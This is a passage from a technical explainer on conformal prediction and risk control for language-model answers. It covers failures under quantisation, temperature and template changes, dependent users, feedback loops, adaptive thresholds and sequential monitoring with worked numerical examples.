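| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Answer rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% → 84.6% | 84.9% → 75.6% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 79.3% | 69.5% → 61.8% | 6.7% → 6.5% |
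| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% → 74.1% | 29.4% → 5.8% | 5.4% → 2.5% |

Average error rates stayed within the limit, but the number of answers Gemma gave fell by four fifths after its accuracy dropped by less than four percentage points. Salem and colleagues call their method robust to quantisation and advise recalibrating whenever the precision changes. The experiment never tested a threshold set at one precision on a model running at another, so the robustness claim holds only for recalibrated systems.

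### One threshold for every setting

Recalibration helps only if the operators know which setting will produce each answer. They may not know this when users can adjust the temperature, or when the software that applies the threshold receives the probabilities without a record of how the model produced them. Doula and Mühlhäuser propose a maximum-threshold rule for such cases.

1. Calibrate separately under each setting that might be in use, which gives 12 thresholds in their audit.
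2. Use the most permissive of them for every new prompt. On the reversed scale of nonconformity scores this is the highest threshold, hence the name. On a confidence scale it is the lowest.

Each tested setting has its own threshold that gives coverage of at least 0.90. Using the lowest of these thresholds keeps coverage at or above 0.90 under every tested setting, because lowering a threshold can only add candidates to the set. The rule gives no guarantee for untested settings. The same idea should work for a system that answers or abstains if the operators use the highest confidence threshold instead, because raising the threshold can only remove confident errors.

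The drawback of the maximum-threshold rule is larger sets. With 4-bit weights, the average set on MMLU-Pro over the four deployment temperatures had 6.2 to 7.8 options, depending on the model, when calibration matched deployment, and 8.6 to 9.3 under the rule. Most of the increase came from the higher temperatures. At 0.5, the average over the eight models rose only from 7.1 to 7.5, because thresholds chosen at that temperature are already among the most permissive. At the other three, the sets must have contained about 9.4 options on average, which is nearly every option in the question. The rule therefore protects users at one temperature but gives them almost no information most of the time.

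Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a method that infers the setting from the probabilities. It counts how many options each of the 12 thresholds would keep, and a small classifier uses these counts to narrow down the possible settings. The method then applies the most permissive threshold among the remaining settings. Half of the error budget of 0.10 covers the risk that the classifier excludes the true setting, so each threshold must meet a budget of 0.05. This stricter budget outweighed the benefit of narrowing down the settings. In the MMLU-Pro test with a temperature of 0.5, the sets were larger than under the maximum-threshold rule for all eight models, and for two models the sets contained almost every option.

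### A new prompt template

Operators often rewrite the instructions that surround a user's question, for example to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Salem and colleagues tested such changes with Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge. They chose a threshold under a default template and applied it under two others, one that asked for explicit reasoning and one in formal academic language. They then recalibrated on examples from each new template. The limit on the selective error rate was again 0.10.

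| Template | Selective error, old threshold | Answer rate, old threshold | Selective error, recalibrated | Answer rate, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.073 | 86.9% | 0.073 | 86.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.203 | 67.4% | 0.067 | 36.0% |
| Formal | 0.078 | 90.0% | 0.078 | 90.0% |

Under the reasoning template, the error rate was twice the limit, even though the system answered fewer questions. Recalibration lowered the error rate to 0.067, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions. The formal template made little difference.

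Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning template spreads the model's probability over more possibilities, which lowers its confidence even in correct answers. This can explain why the system answered fewer questions, but not why it made more mistakes. Confident errors rose from 6.3% of all questions (0.869 × 0.073) to 13.7% (0.674 × 0.203). If the template had only lowered confidence, fewer wrong answers would have passed the old threshold. It must therefore have made the model wrong more often, or more confident when it was wrong.

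So more than the scores changed. If a template changes the model's answers, the old grades no longer apply, and the operators have to grade the new answers before they recalibrate. The experiment used one model and two alternative templates, so it cannot show which kinds of rewording are harmless.

### Claims from another model

Claim filtering depends on even more components, starting with the model that writes the response. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration claims come from a different model. They set a threshold using 50 human-graded GPT-4 examples published by Mohri and Hashimoto, then used it to filter responses from three small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. For comparison, they also set thresholds using each model's own answers to 50 prompts. The prompts asked for biographies, solutions to mathematics problems and answers to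 questions typed into Google.

With the GPT-4 examples, the share of responses without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. It fell most on mathematics. When Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, the filter still met the target with some scorers, which are small models that check whether a text supports a claim, but it deleted many true claims. Results with the same scorers differed for the other two models' responses, so operators cannot rely on a particular scorer to keep the filter on target.

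The grader changed along with the writer. People graded the GPT-4 claims and a language model, gpt-5-nano, graded the others, so some of the shortfall may reflect a stricter or more lenient grader. With a calibration set of 50 and a budget of 0.10, chance can also shift the true error rate by about four percentage points. A slight shortfall would therefore be weak evidence, but the drop on mathematics is stronger evidence.

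### Plausible false claims

A system can also start writing worse responses to the same prompts, for example because irrelevant text in its input misleads it. Chen and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test response with false ones.

1. For each claim to be replaced, gpt-5-nano wrote a false version that looked like a mistake a model could plausibly make, given the question and the reference text.
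2. A second prompt asked whether the claim might be one of the language model's own.
3. If the reply was no, they discarded the claim and generated another.

On biographies, the share of responses without a false claim dropped sharply as the proportion of inserted claims rose. The drop is steep partly because a response counts as an error if even one false claim survives the filter. Suppose the filter misses each inserted claim with probability 0.30, independently of the others. It removes all the inserted claims 70% of the time when a response has one, but only 34% of the time when it has three. At very high targets, the filter removed more of the false claims, but it also removed most of the true ones.

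Chen and colleagues then inserted false claims into the calibration responses too, varying the proportion there while keeping it at 25% in the test responses. The filter still fell far short of the target when the calibration proportion was 10%, but met it again at 25%, when the two sets matched.

But many more responses were now empty, because the scorers could not reliably tell the inserted claims from true ones. A threshold high enough to exclude the false claims also excluded most of the true ones. Matching the calibration set to the new conditions restores the guarantee, but it does not make the scores better at separating true claims from false ones. Operators would also have to know how many false claims to expect. If they guess too low, the error rate exceeds the budget, and if they guess too high, the filter probably deletes more than it needs to.

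### Whether the system is part of the prompt

The definition of score shift assumes that the prompt can be separated from the system. This is hard to do when a model reads text from sources other than the user. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to about 74% when models also read other models' unanimous wrong answers. Hu and Su count only the question as the input and treat the other models' answers as part of the mechanism that produces the score, because operators calibrate on questions and state the guarantee in terms of questions. Under this definition, the inputs have not changed, so there is no covariate shift to correct.

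The alternative is to define the input as the question together with everything else that affects the score, such as the other models' answers, the template, the temperature and the precision. A single fixed function then maps inputs to scores, and each input keeps its correct answer. Under this definition, changing the system changes only the mix of inputs, so it is a covariate shift.

Reweighting the calibration examples does not help under this redefinition, because no input in the calibration set has the new template. Every calibration example therefore has a weight of zero, and the system can only return every possible answer or abstain.

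Reweighting is possible if the calibration set already includes the new conditions. Suppose the operators randomly assign half of the calibration prompts to a temperature of 0.5 and the other half to 1. If 80% of live prompts later run at 0.5, dividing the live shares by the calibration shares gives weights of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the examples at 0.5 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for those at 1. These ratios are exact if the operators log the settings, unlike ratios that a classifier has to estimate from text. The operators could also calibrate separately for each temperature, as with any other group.

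Pooling the examples without weighting them gives a guarantee that holds on average over the mix of settings, provided that live prompts have the same mix. Coverage can fall short when the mix differs. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that a threshold from all 12 settings pooled gave coverage of only 0.686 on MMLU-Pro when every test question used 4-bit model weights and a temperature of 0.5.

Whether score shift counts as a new kind of shift therefore depends mostly on how shift is defined. Which repair works depends on whether the calibration set contains examples of the new conditions. Conditions that vary from user to user, such as the earlier messages in a chat or the documents a search returns, belong in the calibration examples, where operators can sample them along with the prompts. Operators can keep the conditions they control, such as the model version and the template, fixed between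 calibrations.

Messages from other people's systems fit neither approach well. Operators can calibrate on past messages, but if someone writes new ones to make the model fail, the past messages are not a fair sample of what comes next.

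## Dependent prompts, feedback and reuse of calibration data

A guarantee can fail even when every new prompt looks like the old ones and nobody has changed the system. If the calibration prompts come from a handful of people, or if users react to the answers they get, the 199 calibration prompts and the new one may not be exchangeable, as the first premise of the rank proof requires. If the operators used the graded prompts to tune the system before choosing the threshold, the score function may not treat all 200 prompts alike, as the second premise requires.

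### Two hundred prompts from ten users

Suppose the operators calibrate on 200 prompts, 20 from each of ten users, and the next prompt will come from somebody new. One user in ten asks about local taxes and, at a given threshold, gets a confident wrong answer to 55% of prompts. For everyone else the rate is 5%, so the average is 0.10. The confident-error rate that the operators measure on their 200 prompts varies for two reasons:

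- which users they happened to draw, with variance 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50² / 10 = 0.00225
- which prompts those users sent, with variance 0.0675 / 200 = 0.00034

Together these terms give a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 200 independent prompts. About 35 independent prompts would estimate the rate equally precisely. Collecting more prompts from the same ten people would hardly help, because the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

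The chance that none of the ten users asks about taxes is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. When that happens, the operators see too few errors and lower the threshold until the general users reach the limit of 19 errors in 200. If this raises the error rate on tax prompts to 70%, the true rate is 0.90 × 0.095 + 0.10 × 0.70, or about 16%. In another 26% of calibrations, two or more of the ten ask about taxes, and the threshold is stricter than it needs to be. Dependence can therefore make the threshold too lenient or too strict, and its main effect is to make a single calibration much less reliable.

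The same problem arises with 200 questions about ten documents, or with ten sampled answers to each of 20 prompts. Sampling from only ten users is not a problem if they are the only users the system will ever have, because a new prompt drawn at random from their traffic is exchangeable with calibration prompts drawn the same way, however similar each person's prompts are.

### The user as the exchangeable unit

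*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) replaces ordinary exchangeability with a version for grouped data. Its example is children sampled from classrooms, where the next child comes from a classroom outside the study. Hierarchical exchangeability requires that the joint distribution stay the same when the groups are reordered and when the cases within a group are reordered. The method can produce candidate sets using data from K calibration users.

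1. Give each calibration user a total weight of 1/(K+1), and divide it equally among that user's prompts.
2. Give the remaining 1/(K+1) to the new user, and place it below all the calibration scores.
3. Take as the threshold the highest calibration score for which the weights below it add up to at most α.

Coverage for a new user's prompt is then at least 1−α, and at most 1−α+2/(K+1) if no two scores tie. With ten users and 20 prompts each, the new user has weight 1/11 and each calibration prompt has weight 1/220. At α = 0.10, at most two calibration prompts can lie below the threshold, because 1/11 + 2/220 = 0.10. Ordinary split conformal prediction would set a threshold with 19 prompts below it. Since 1/11 + 19/220 is about 0.177, that threshold guarantees only 82% coverage for new users.

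Confident errors allow an even simpler approach. The operators can apply conformal risk control with one loss per user, namely the share of that user's prompts that receive a confident wrong answer. The rule becomes

(sum of the users' error shares + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ 0.10.

The table shows how many confident errors this allows among 200 calibration prompts.

| Users | Prompts per user | Errors allowed |
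|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 |
| 40 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |

With fewer than nine users, the system has to abstain on everything, as it did with fewer than nine independent prompts. Operators who can collect 200 grades should therefore spread them over as many users as possible.

This version also works for conversations, in which later prompts depend on earlier ones. Because the loss is averaged over all the turns in a conversation, their order can matter as long as whole conversations are exchangeable. Both methods count every user equally, so the guarantee is about a typical user, not a typical prompt. If one user with unusual questions sends half of the prompts, the error rate over all prompts can be quite different from the average across users.

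Another option is to pick one prompt per user at random and apply the ordinary method. Lee and colleagues compared this with their hierarchical method on simulated numerical data, with a coverage target of 80%. With ten calibration groups, average coverage was 81.8% for one case per group and 85.5% for the hierarchical method. With 50 groups, it was 80.5% and 81.3%. Picking one case per group came closer to the target on average, but its coverage varied more from trial to trial because it discards most of the data. With 50 groups, the standard deviation was about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the hierarchical method.

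A returning user is a different case because the operators may already have a few graded prompts from that person. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to a new observation from a group with some known members. Barber and colleagues' total-variation bound also covers dependent data, but it too requires distances that operators do not know.

### Users who rephrase until they get an answer

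A system's answers and abstentions can affect which prompts it receives next. At the threshold of 0.57, the example system abstains on 61 of the 199 calibration prompts, and 33 of the withheld answers were wrong. Suppose that users rephrase a question whenever the system abstains. The model's answer stays the same, but the new wording raises its confidence above the threshold for a third of the correct withheld answers and a third of the wrong ones.

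After one round of rephrasing, users have received 11 more wrong answers, for a total of 30 on 199 questions, or 15%. After two rounds, the rate is about 19%. If users keep rephrasing until they get an answer, they receive all 52 wrong answers, and the error rate is 26%, the same as with no threshold. Each rephrased prompt looks ordinary, and the error rate per prompt rises more slowly than the rate per question because every attempt counts as another prompt. After one round, the rate per prompt is 30 in 260, or 11.5%.

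People who come to trust a tool may also bring it harder questions, which raises the error rate. If the tool keeps abstaining on tax questions, people may take those questions elsewhere, which leaves an easier mix of prompts. In both cases the new prompts depend on the threshold, and the threshold depends on the calibration grades. Swapping a calibration prompt with a later one therefore changes the probability of the whole sequence. The weighting method for covariate shift does not cover this situation, because it assumes that the new mix of prompts is independent of the calibration data.

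### A guarantee for any distribution, if someone knows it

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that a conformal method with valid coverage exists even for data like these. They return to the bag of scores in the rank proof. Let z₁, …, z_{n+1} be the prompts in the bag with their correct answers, and f the joint probability density of the sequence in a given order. The probability that z_i is the new one is

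(sum of f over all orders in which z_i comes last) / (sum of f over all orders).

Under exchangeability, this is 1/200 for each of 200 prompts. Otherwise the probabilities differ, and the method uses them as weights on the scores.

For example, suppose one calibration prompt is followed by one new prompt, and the calibration prompt is equally likely to be easy or hard. After getting an answer to an easy prompt, the user brings a hard one next with probability 0.8. After a hard prompt, the user brings an easy one with probability 0.5. "Easy, then hard" therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and "hard, then easy" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the bag contains one easy and one hard prompt, the hard one is the new prompt with probability 0.40/0.65, or about 62%, so its score needs more weight than the easy prompt's.

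Prinster and colleagues name two obstacles. One is computation, since 200 prompts have 200! orders, a number with 375 digits. The other is that f is usually unknown, and avoiding assumptions about it was the whole point of conformal prediction. They get around both in a special case in which each prompt keeps its correct answer and only the choice of prompts depends on the past. The density then splits into two products:

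f = ∏ p(x_j | everything before it) × ∏ p(y_j | x_j).

The second product is the same in every order and cancels, so there is no need to know how likely each answer is. This leaves the probabilities of choosing each x_j next. To save computation, the method uses only the last few of these choices.

In the experiments, software made the choices, so these probabilities were known exactly. In one test, the program repeatedly picked a protein to measure, with a probability that rose exponentially with the protein's predicted quality. Standard conformal prediction and a method that allows for only one step of feedback fell below the coverage target. The new method stayed above it for ten steps when it accounted for the last three or four choices, although its intervals were sometimes infinitely wide. In experiments reported in the appendix, limiting how aggressively the program could choose kept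 the intervals finite.

No such record exists for live users. For every prompt in the bag, the operators would need the probability that a person types it after a particular history of answers and abstentions. They can know these probabilities when their own software selects the prompts, for example when it picks which logged prompts to send to graders. The result is useful in that case, but it doesn't help when a user rephrases a question until the system answers.

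### Lowering the threshold in small steps

Risk control can allow for users' reactions without modelling each prompt if the reactions are not too strong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study performative predictions, which change what they predict. They assume that the distribution of losses shifts by at most γ times the change in the threshold. The operators choose a number τ at least as large as γ and proceed as follows.

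1. Start with a threshold so strict that no errors occur. For a system that can abstain, this means abstaining on everything.
2. Grade a fresh sample of the prompts that users send under the current threshold.
3. Move to the lowest threshold at which the error rate in the sample, plus a margin for sampling error, plus τ times the change in threshold, is at most α.
4. Repeat until the threshold hardly moves.

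Suppose the current threshold is 0.90, τ is 0.5 and the sampling margin is 0.04. In the example system, a threshold of 0.80 has a confident-error rate of 3.5% among current prompts. The sum for 0.80 is 0.035 + 0.04 + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.125, which exceeds the budget of 0.10. If the rate at 0.85 is 2%, the sum there is 0.085, so the operators can move to 0.85 and grade again. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every threshold along the way meets the limit in the population it creates.

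The method needs many graded prompts. With 199 prompts and δ = 0.05, the simplest sampling margin in the paper (Hoeffding's inequality) is 0.096 even with only one step, which uses almost all of a 10% error budget. The paper's own experiment used 2,000 cases per step. It simulated loan applicants who lower their apparent risk when that gets them approved, and the error rate stayed within the limit whenever τ was large enough. The experiment did not involve language models. The guarantee also depends on γ, which operators can estimate only from what they know about their users.

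*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) requires coverage to hold at the point where the system and its users have settled, so that redeploying the system would change nothing further. The paper uses a sensitivity L to measure how strongly users react to the system. It proves that when L is 1 or more, any procedure based on a finite sample must, in some environment, either miss its coverage target or return every possible answer.

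### The best of twenty versions

Operators often try several versions of a prompt template or confidence score and keep the one that does best on the calibration set. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 199 prompts, each with a threshold fixed in advance. All 20 have a true confident-error rate of 10%, and their results are independent. A typical version makes about 20 confident errors, but the best of the 20 makes about 12 on average, so the operators would report a rate of about 6% instead of the true 10%.

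The same search defeats a high-assurance test. Each version passes learn-then-test by chance with a probability of 3.4%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Dividing δ by 20 restores 95% assurance but reduces the errors allowed from 12 to 8.

Choosing the threshold separately for each version does not avoid the problem. Each version's true error rate then follows a Beta(20, 180) distribution, with a mean of 0.10. If all 20 scores are equally good, the version that answers the most prompts will tend to be one whose threshold is too low by chance. In the worst case, that version has the highest true error rate of the 20, and this maximum averages about 14%. Real versions of one template give similar results on the same prompts, so the increase over 10% would probably be smaller.

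Picking a version by its calibration grades, or rewriting the template after reading the failures on the calibration set, usually raises the true error rate. Both break the symmetry that the rank proof assumes, just as training the scorer on the calibration set does.

The easiest remedy is to split the graded prompts, using 100 to choose a version and 99 to set its threshold. The average guarantee is then valid again and allows nine confident errors among the 99. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) avoids the split for candidate sets. It repeats the selection with each possible answer to the new prompt, just as full conformal prediction repeats training, so it requires a list of possible answers.

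Some reuse of calibration data is harmless. *Calibration Count Reuse* (2026) allows scores to depend on the pooled text of the calibration and new prompts, but does not allow the method's settings to be chosen using the calibration outcomes. Operators could, for example, adjust scores for the average length of all the prompts without looking at any outcomes.

A subtler mistake is to let the system's past decisions determine which cases are used for calibration. Operators might use only the earlier prompts that the system answered, because only those have grades. If the rule for answering has changed over time, those prompts were selected differently from the new prompt and may not be exchangeable with it. In a simulation in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025), all but one of the existing methods of choosing past cases missed the target error rate, while rules designed to preserve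 exchangeability met it.

### Calibration prompts in the training data

Suppose the language model memorised the answers to 60 of the 199 calibration prompts during training and never gets them wrong. All the calibration errors then come from the other 139 prompts, but the rule still allows 19 errors. The true error rate on new prompts follows a Beta(20, 120) distribution and averages 20/140, or 14.3%. The average would be 11.1% with 20 memorised prompts and 20% with 100.

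*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) proves a worst-case bound for this kind of leakage and concludes that split conformal prediction tolerates it if only a small share of the data has leaked. The paper also notes that leakage is hard to rule out for models trained on much of the internet. The safest precaution is to write new calibration prompts after the model's training ends, although new wording doesn't help if the underlying question and answer were already in the training data.

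### Updating the threshold after every answer

All these failures have in common that the calibration set no longer represents what comes next. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by learning from each new case as it arrives. Their method keeps a working error budget α_t, which may differ from the target α. For each prompt, the system builds a candidate set using α_t, then someone reveals the correct answer, and the budget changes by

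α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not. The γ here is a step size, for which Gibbs and Candès use 0.005 in their experiments. The table follows the example system, with 199 calibration scores and a target of 0.10, through four prompts.

| Prompt | Working budget | Threshold | Correct answer | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
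| 1 | 0.1000 | 20th lowest score | missed | −0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 19th lowest | included | +0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 19th lowest | included | +0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 19th lowest | missed | −0.0045 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 18th lowest | | |

Each miss makes the sets more conservative and nine hits reverse that change, so the working budget stays level only when one prompt in ten is a miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the prompts. If the working budget falls below zero, the system returns every possible answer, which cannot be a miss, so the budget rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, which is always a miss, so the budget falls. It can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1+γ. Since every miss beyond the target lowers it by a fixed amount, the number of excess misses must also stay within limits. Gibbs and Candès show that after T prompts

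|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting budget of 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 prompts. Most of this margin covers the case of too few misses. The same argument shows that the number of misses can exceed 10% of the prompts by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21, so there are at most 121 misses after 1,000 prompts. This limit holds even if all the prompts come from one user, users react to every answer, or the operators tuned the original score on its own calibration set.

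Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, which they ordered by time zone to imitate election night. With a fixed error budget, coverage repeatedly fell below the 90% target. With the adaptive budget, it deviated from 90% about as much as it would if errors occurred independently at a 10% rate. They tested 12 stocks and showed results for four on which the fixed method clearly failed, but reported that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

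### Misses in a row

An average error rate over time is a poor guide to any particular prompt. A system that returned every possible answer nine times and an empty set the tenth time would have a long-run error rate of exactly 0.10 and would be useless. The adaptive method can also miss many times in a row. Starting from a working budget of 0.10, the budget drops below zero, forcing the system to return every possible answer, only after 23 consecutive misses. After a long run of easy prompts, the budget may have climbed to 0.50, and the same drop then takes 112 misses. If the missed prompts all come from one person, the earlier successes with other users do not help that person.

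A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets swing more between too small and too large. In Prinster and colleagues' tests with a program that chose its own data points, adaptive conformal inference was among the methods whose coverage fell below the target at individual steps. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up to adaptive conformal inference, introduces a method that adjusts to the size of the shift and bounds the error over shorter periods. This yields a bound on coverage at a given time only if coverage changes smoothly with the working budget.

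Adaptation also has a drawback when prompts are independent. A perfect fixed threshold would produce about 1,000 misses in 10,000 independent prompts, with a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method allows at most 1,021. To stay closer to the target than chance would allow, it has to become too cautious after bad luck and too lenient after good luck. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this drawback is avoidable. The paper requires the average error rate over T steps to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence. If β is at most 1/2, a method can meet this requirement and still do as well on independent data as split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Stricter requirements force larger errors in coverage at individual steps. The paper's method uses the split conformal threshold and overrides it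 only when the long-run limit is at risk of being exceeded.

### Grades after every answer

The update rule requires feedback on whether each set contained the correct answer before the next prompt arrives. This is easy to get for share prices, which are known the next day, but most language-model answers are never graded. Gibbs and Candès leave open the problem of correct answers that arrive late or in batches.

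A system that answers or abstains needs somewhat fewer grades, because an abstention is never a confident error and only the answers need grading. At the example system's answer rate, this is still 69% of all prompts. The system can adjust its confidence threshold directly, raising it by η(1−α) after a confident error and lowering it by ηα after any other prompt, where η is the step size. With η = 0.05, one confident error raises the threshold from 0.57 to 0.615, and each other prompt lowers it by 0.005.

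Operators can reduce the work further by grading a random sample of prompts and updating only on those. The long-run limit then applies to the sample and, because the selection is random, approximately to the rest. User complaints can't replace the random sample, because people don't report wrong answers they don't notice.

If each rephrasing counts as a separate prompt, the adaptive method can hold the error rate at 10% per prompt while more than 10% of questions end in a wrong answer. To limit errors per question, the operators have to group the attempts at each question and update the method once per question, after the user has received an answer or given up.

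## How violations show up and how they are detected

Operators of a running system can monitor the answer rate, the distribution of confidence scores, errors in a random sample of graded prompts, errors by topic, and complaints. The answer rate and the scores require no grading and respond quickly. Over 1,000 live prompts, chance moves an answer rate of 69% by only about 1.5 percentage points, so a drop to 60% is obvious within days. Finding errors takes a grader's time, and complaints come late and from only some of the people affected.

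*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for assessing a guarantee's validity over the whole stream of prompts, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and model updates alter the responses. The table lists the signs of each kind of failure that operators would see if they monitored that stream.

| What has gone wrong | Answer rate and scores | Graded random sample | Pattern |
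|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the calibration set was unlucky | Steady | A few points off 10% from launch | Too many errors or too many abstentions |
| The confidence score ranks answers badly | Low answer rate from launch | Within budget | Too many abstentions |
| The average hides a weak group | Steady | About 10% overall, far more on one topic | Sound average, one failing group |
| Covariate shift | Usually move with the mix of topics | Overall rate moves, rate for each kind of prompt stays put | Too many errors or too many abstentions |
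| Label shift | Predicted categories change their shares | Overall rate moves, rate within each true category stays put | Too many errors or too many abstentions |
| Concept shift | Unchanged | Errors rise on the affected topic | Nothing visible without grades |
| Score shift upwards | Jump on the day of a system change | Errors rise | Too many errors |
| Score shift downwards | Drop on that day | Errors usually fall | Too many abstentions |
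| Calibration prompts came from a few users | Differ from user to user | Off target from launch, with errors clustered by user | Too many errors or too many abstentions |
| Users rephrase after an abstention | Near-copies follow abstentions | Errors per question rise faster than errors per prompt | Too many errors |
| Operators tuned on the calibration prompts, or the model trained on them | May differ from calibration from the first day | Too high from launch | Too many errors |
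| The grader shares the model's misconceptions | Unchanged | Looks normal | Nothing visible, even with that grader's grades |

Timing helps tell these apart. A rate that is wrong from the first day suggests a problem with the calibration set. A jump on the day of a software update suggests score shift, and a slow drift suggests the users or the facts are changing.

### How many grades it takes to notice

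Suppose the confident-error rate has risen from 10% to 15%. The operators grade n fresh prompts and test whether the rate is still 10%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The corresponding points of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 · √(0.10 · 0.90) + 0.842 · √(0.15 · 0.85)) / 0.05]² = (0.794/0.05)² ≈ 252.

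An exact calculation with whole numbers of errors is slightly less favourable. With 250 prompts, the operators should raise the alarm at 34 or more confident errors. They would then raise it about 4% of the time if the true rate is 10%, and about 76% of the time if it is 15%. Increasing that 76% to 80% takes about 270 prompts.

Detecting such a rise in a single topic also takes about 250 graded prompts from that topic. If tax questions make up a tenth of the traffic, operators who sample at random have to grade about 2,500 prompts to get that many. But an error rate of 55% on tax questions would be obvious from the 25 or so tax prompts in a sample of 250. Testing many topics also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 topics and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

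### When the old rate is uncertain too

The calculation above assumes that the rate used to be exactly 10%. With 199 calibration prompts, the true rate varies from one calibration to the next according to the Beta distribution. If every assumption holds, the number of confident errors among 250 new prompts has a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 4.7 for a known rate of 10%.

An alarm at 34 errors would therefore go off about 12% of the time even if nothing had failed. To bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, the operators have to set the alarm at 38 errors. If a shift then multiplies the error rate by 1.5, whatever it was before, they detect it slightly less than half the time. Even with unlimited new grades, they would detect it only about 64% of the time, because a rate of 14% could come from either a shift or an unlucky calibration. With 999 calibration prompts, about 400 new grades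 would be enough to detect it the desired 80% of the time.

So with 250 grades, operators can tell whether the error rate is above the budget, but often cannot tell whether an assumption has failed. An unlucky threshold and a shift harm users in the same way, so operators can act on a high rate before they know the cause.

Anyone monitoring a model also has to decide how often to check for violations. A test with a 5% false-alarm risk, repeated every month on fresh prompts, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated a more extreme case, in which an ordinary statistical bound with a 10% error rate was recomputed as data arrived. The share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the permitted risk among all the checks prevents this but makes the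 test much less sensitive.

### Betting against exchangeability

Sequential tests let operators check for violations after every prompt without raising the risk of a false alarm. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use such a test, a betting game of the kind described earlier, to decide when a model needs retraining.

1. Choose a score that is low when something looks wrong, such as the confidence score of the correct answer.
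2. When the n-th prompt arrives, compute its conformal p-value,

   p = (number of lower scores + θ · number of equal scores) / n,

   where the counts run over all n prompts so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 9 of 199 calibration scores are lower and none are equal, p is between 9/200 and 10/200, or about 0.05.
3. If the prompts are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, by the same argument about ranks as before, and independent of one another.
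4. Start with a capital of 1. Before each p-value appears, choose a betting function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, so that the bet is fair. One choice is f(p) = 1.5 − p, which pays when p is below 0.5.
5. Multiply the capital by f(p) and continue with the next prompt.

The running product is a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the product ever reaches c is at most 1/c if the data are exchangeable. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the operators check.

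The table follows the bet 1.5 − p through two invented series of five prompts.

| Prompt | p-value, no change | Capital | p-value, after a change | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 3.21 |

A capital of 3.21 is weak evidence, but if the p-values continued to be spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the capital would typically grow by 19% per prompt and pass 100 after about 27 prompts.

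Operators seldom know whether a change will make the p-values too low or too high. The strategy that Vovk and colleagues call the Simple Jumper divides the capital equally between a bet on low values, a bet on high values and no bet. At each step it takes 1% of the money from each of the three and shares the total equally among them, so that a losing bet can recover if the direction changes.

In a test on wine ratings, the speed of detection depended heavily on the score the monitor used. A model learned to predict the quality of white wines, and the monitor then saw 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100 and the signed prediction error as the score, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest. With the absolute error and a third type of model, the median delay was 720, and at least a quarter of the runs raised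 no alarm. The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, ignored the ratings and measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the training data.

### Capital lost while nothing changes

A gambler who bets on a fair game gradually loses money. The constant bet in the example typically loses about 4% of the capital per prompt while nothing changes, so after 200 uneventful prompts the capital is about 0.0001. If the same change then occurs, an alarm takes about 80 prompts instead of 27. When Vovk shuffled a set of 9,298 handwritten digits, the capital ended at 0.014, compared with 4.71 × 10¹⁸ for the digits in their original order, which is not exchangeable.

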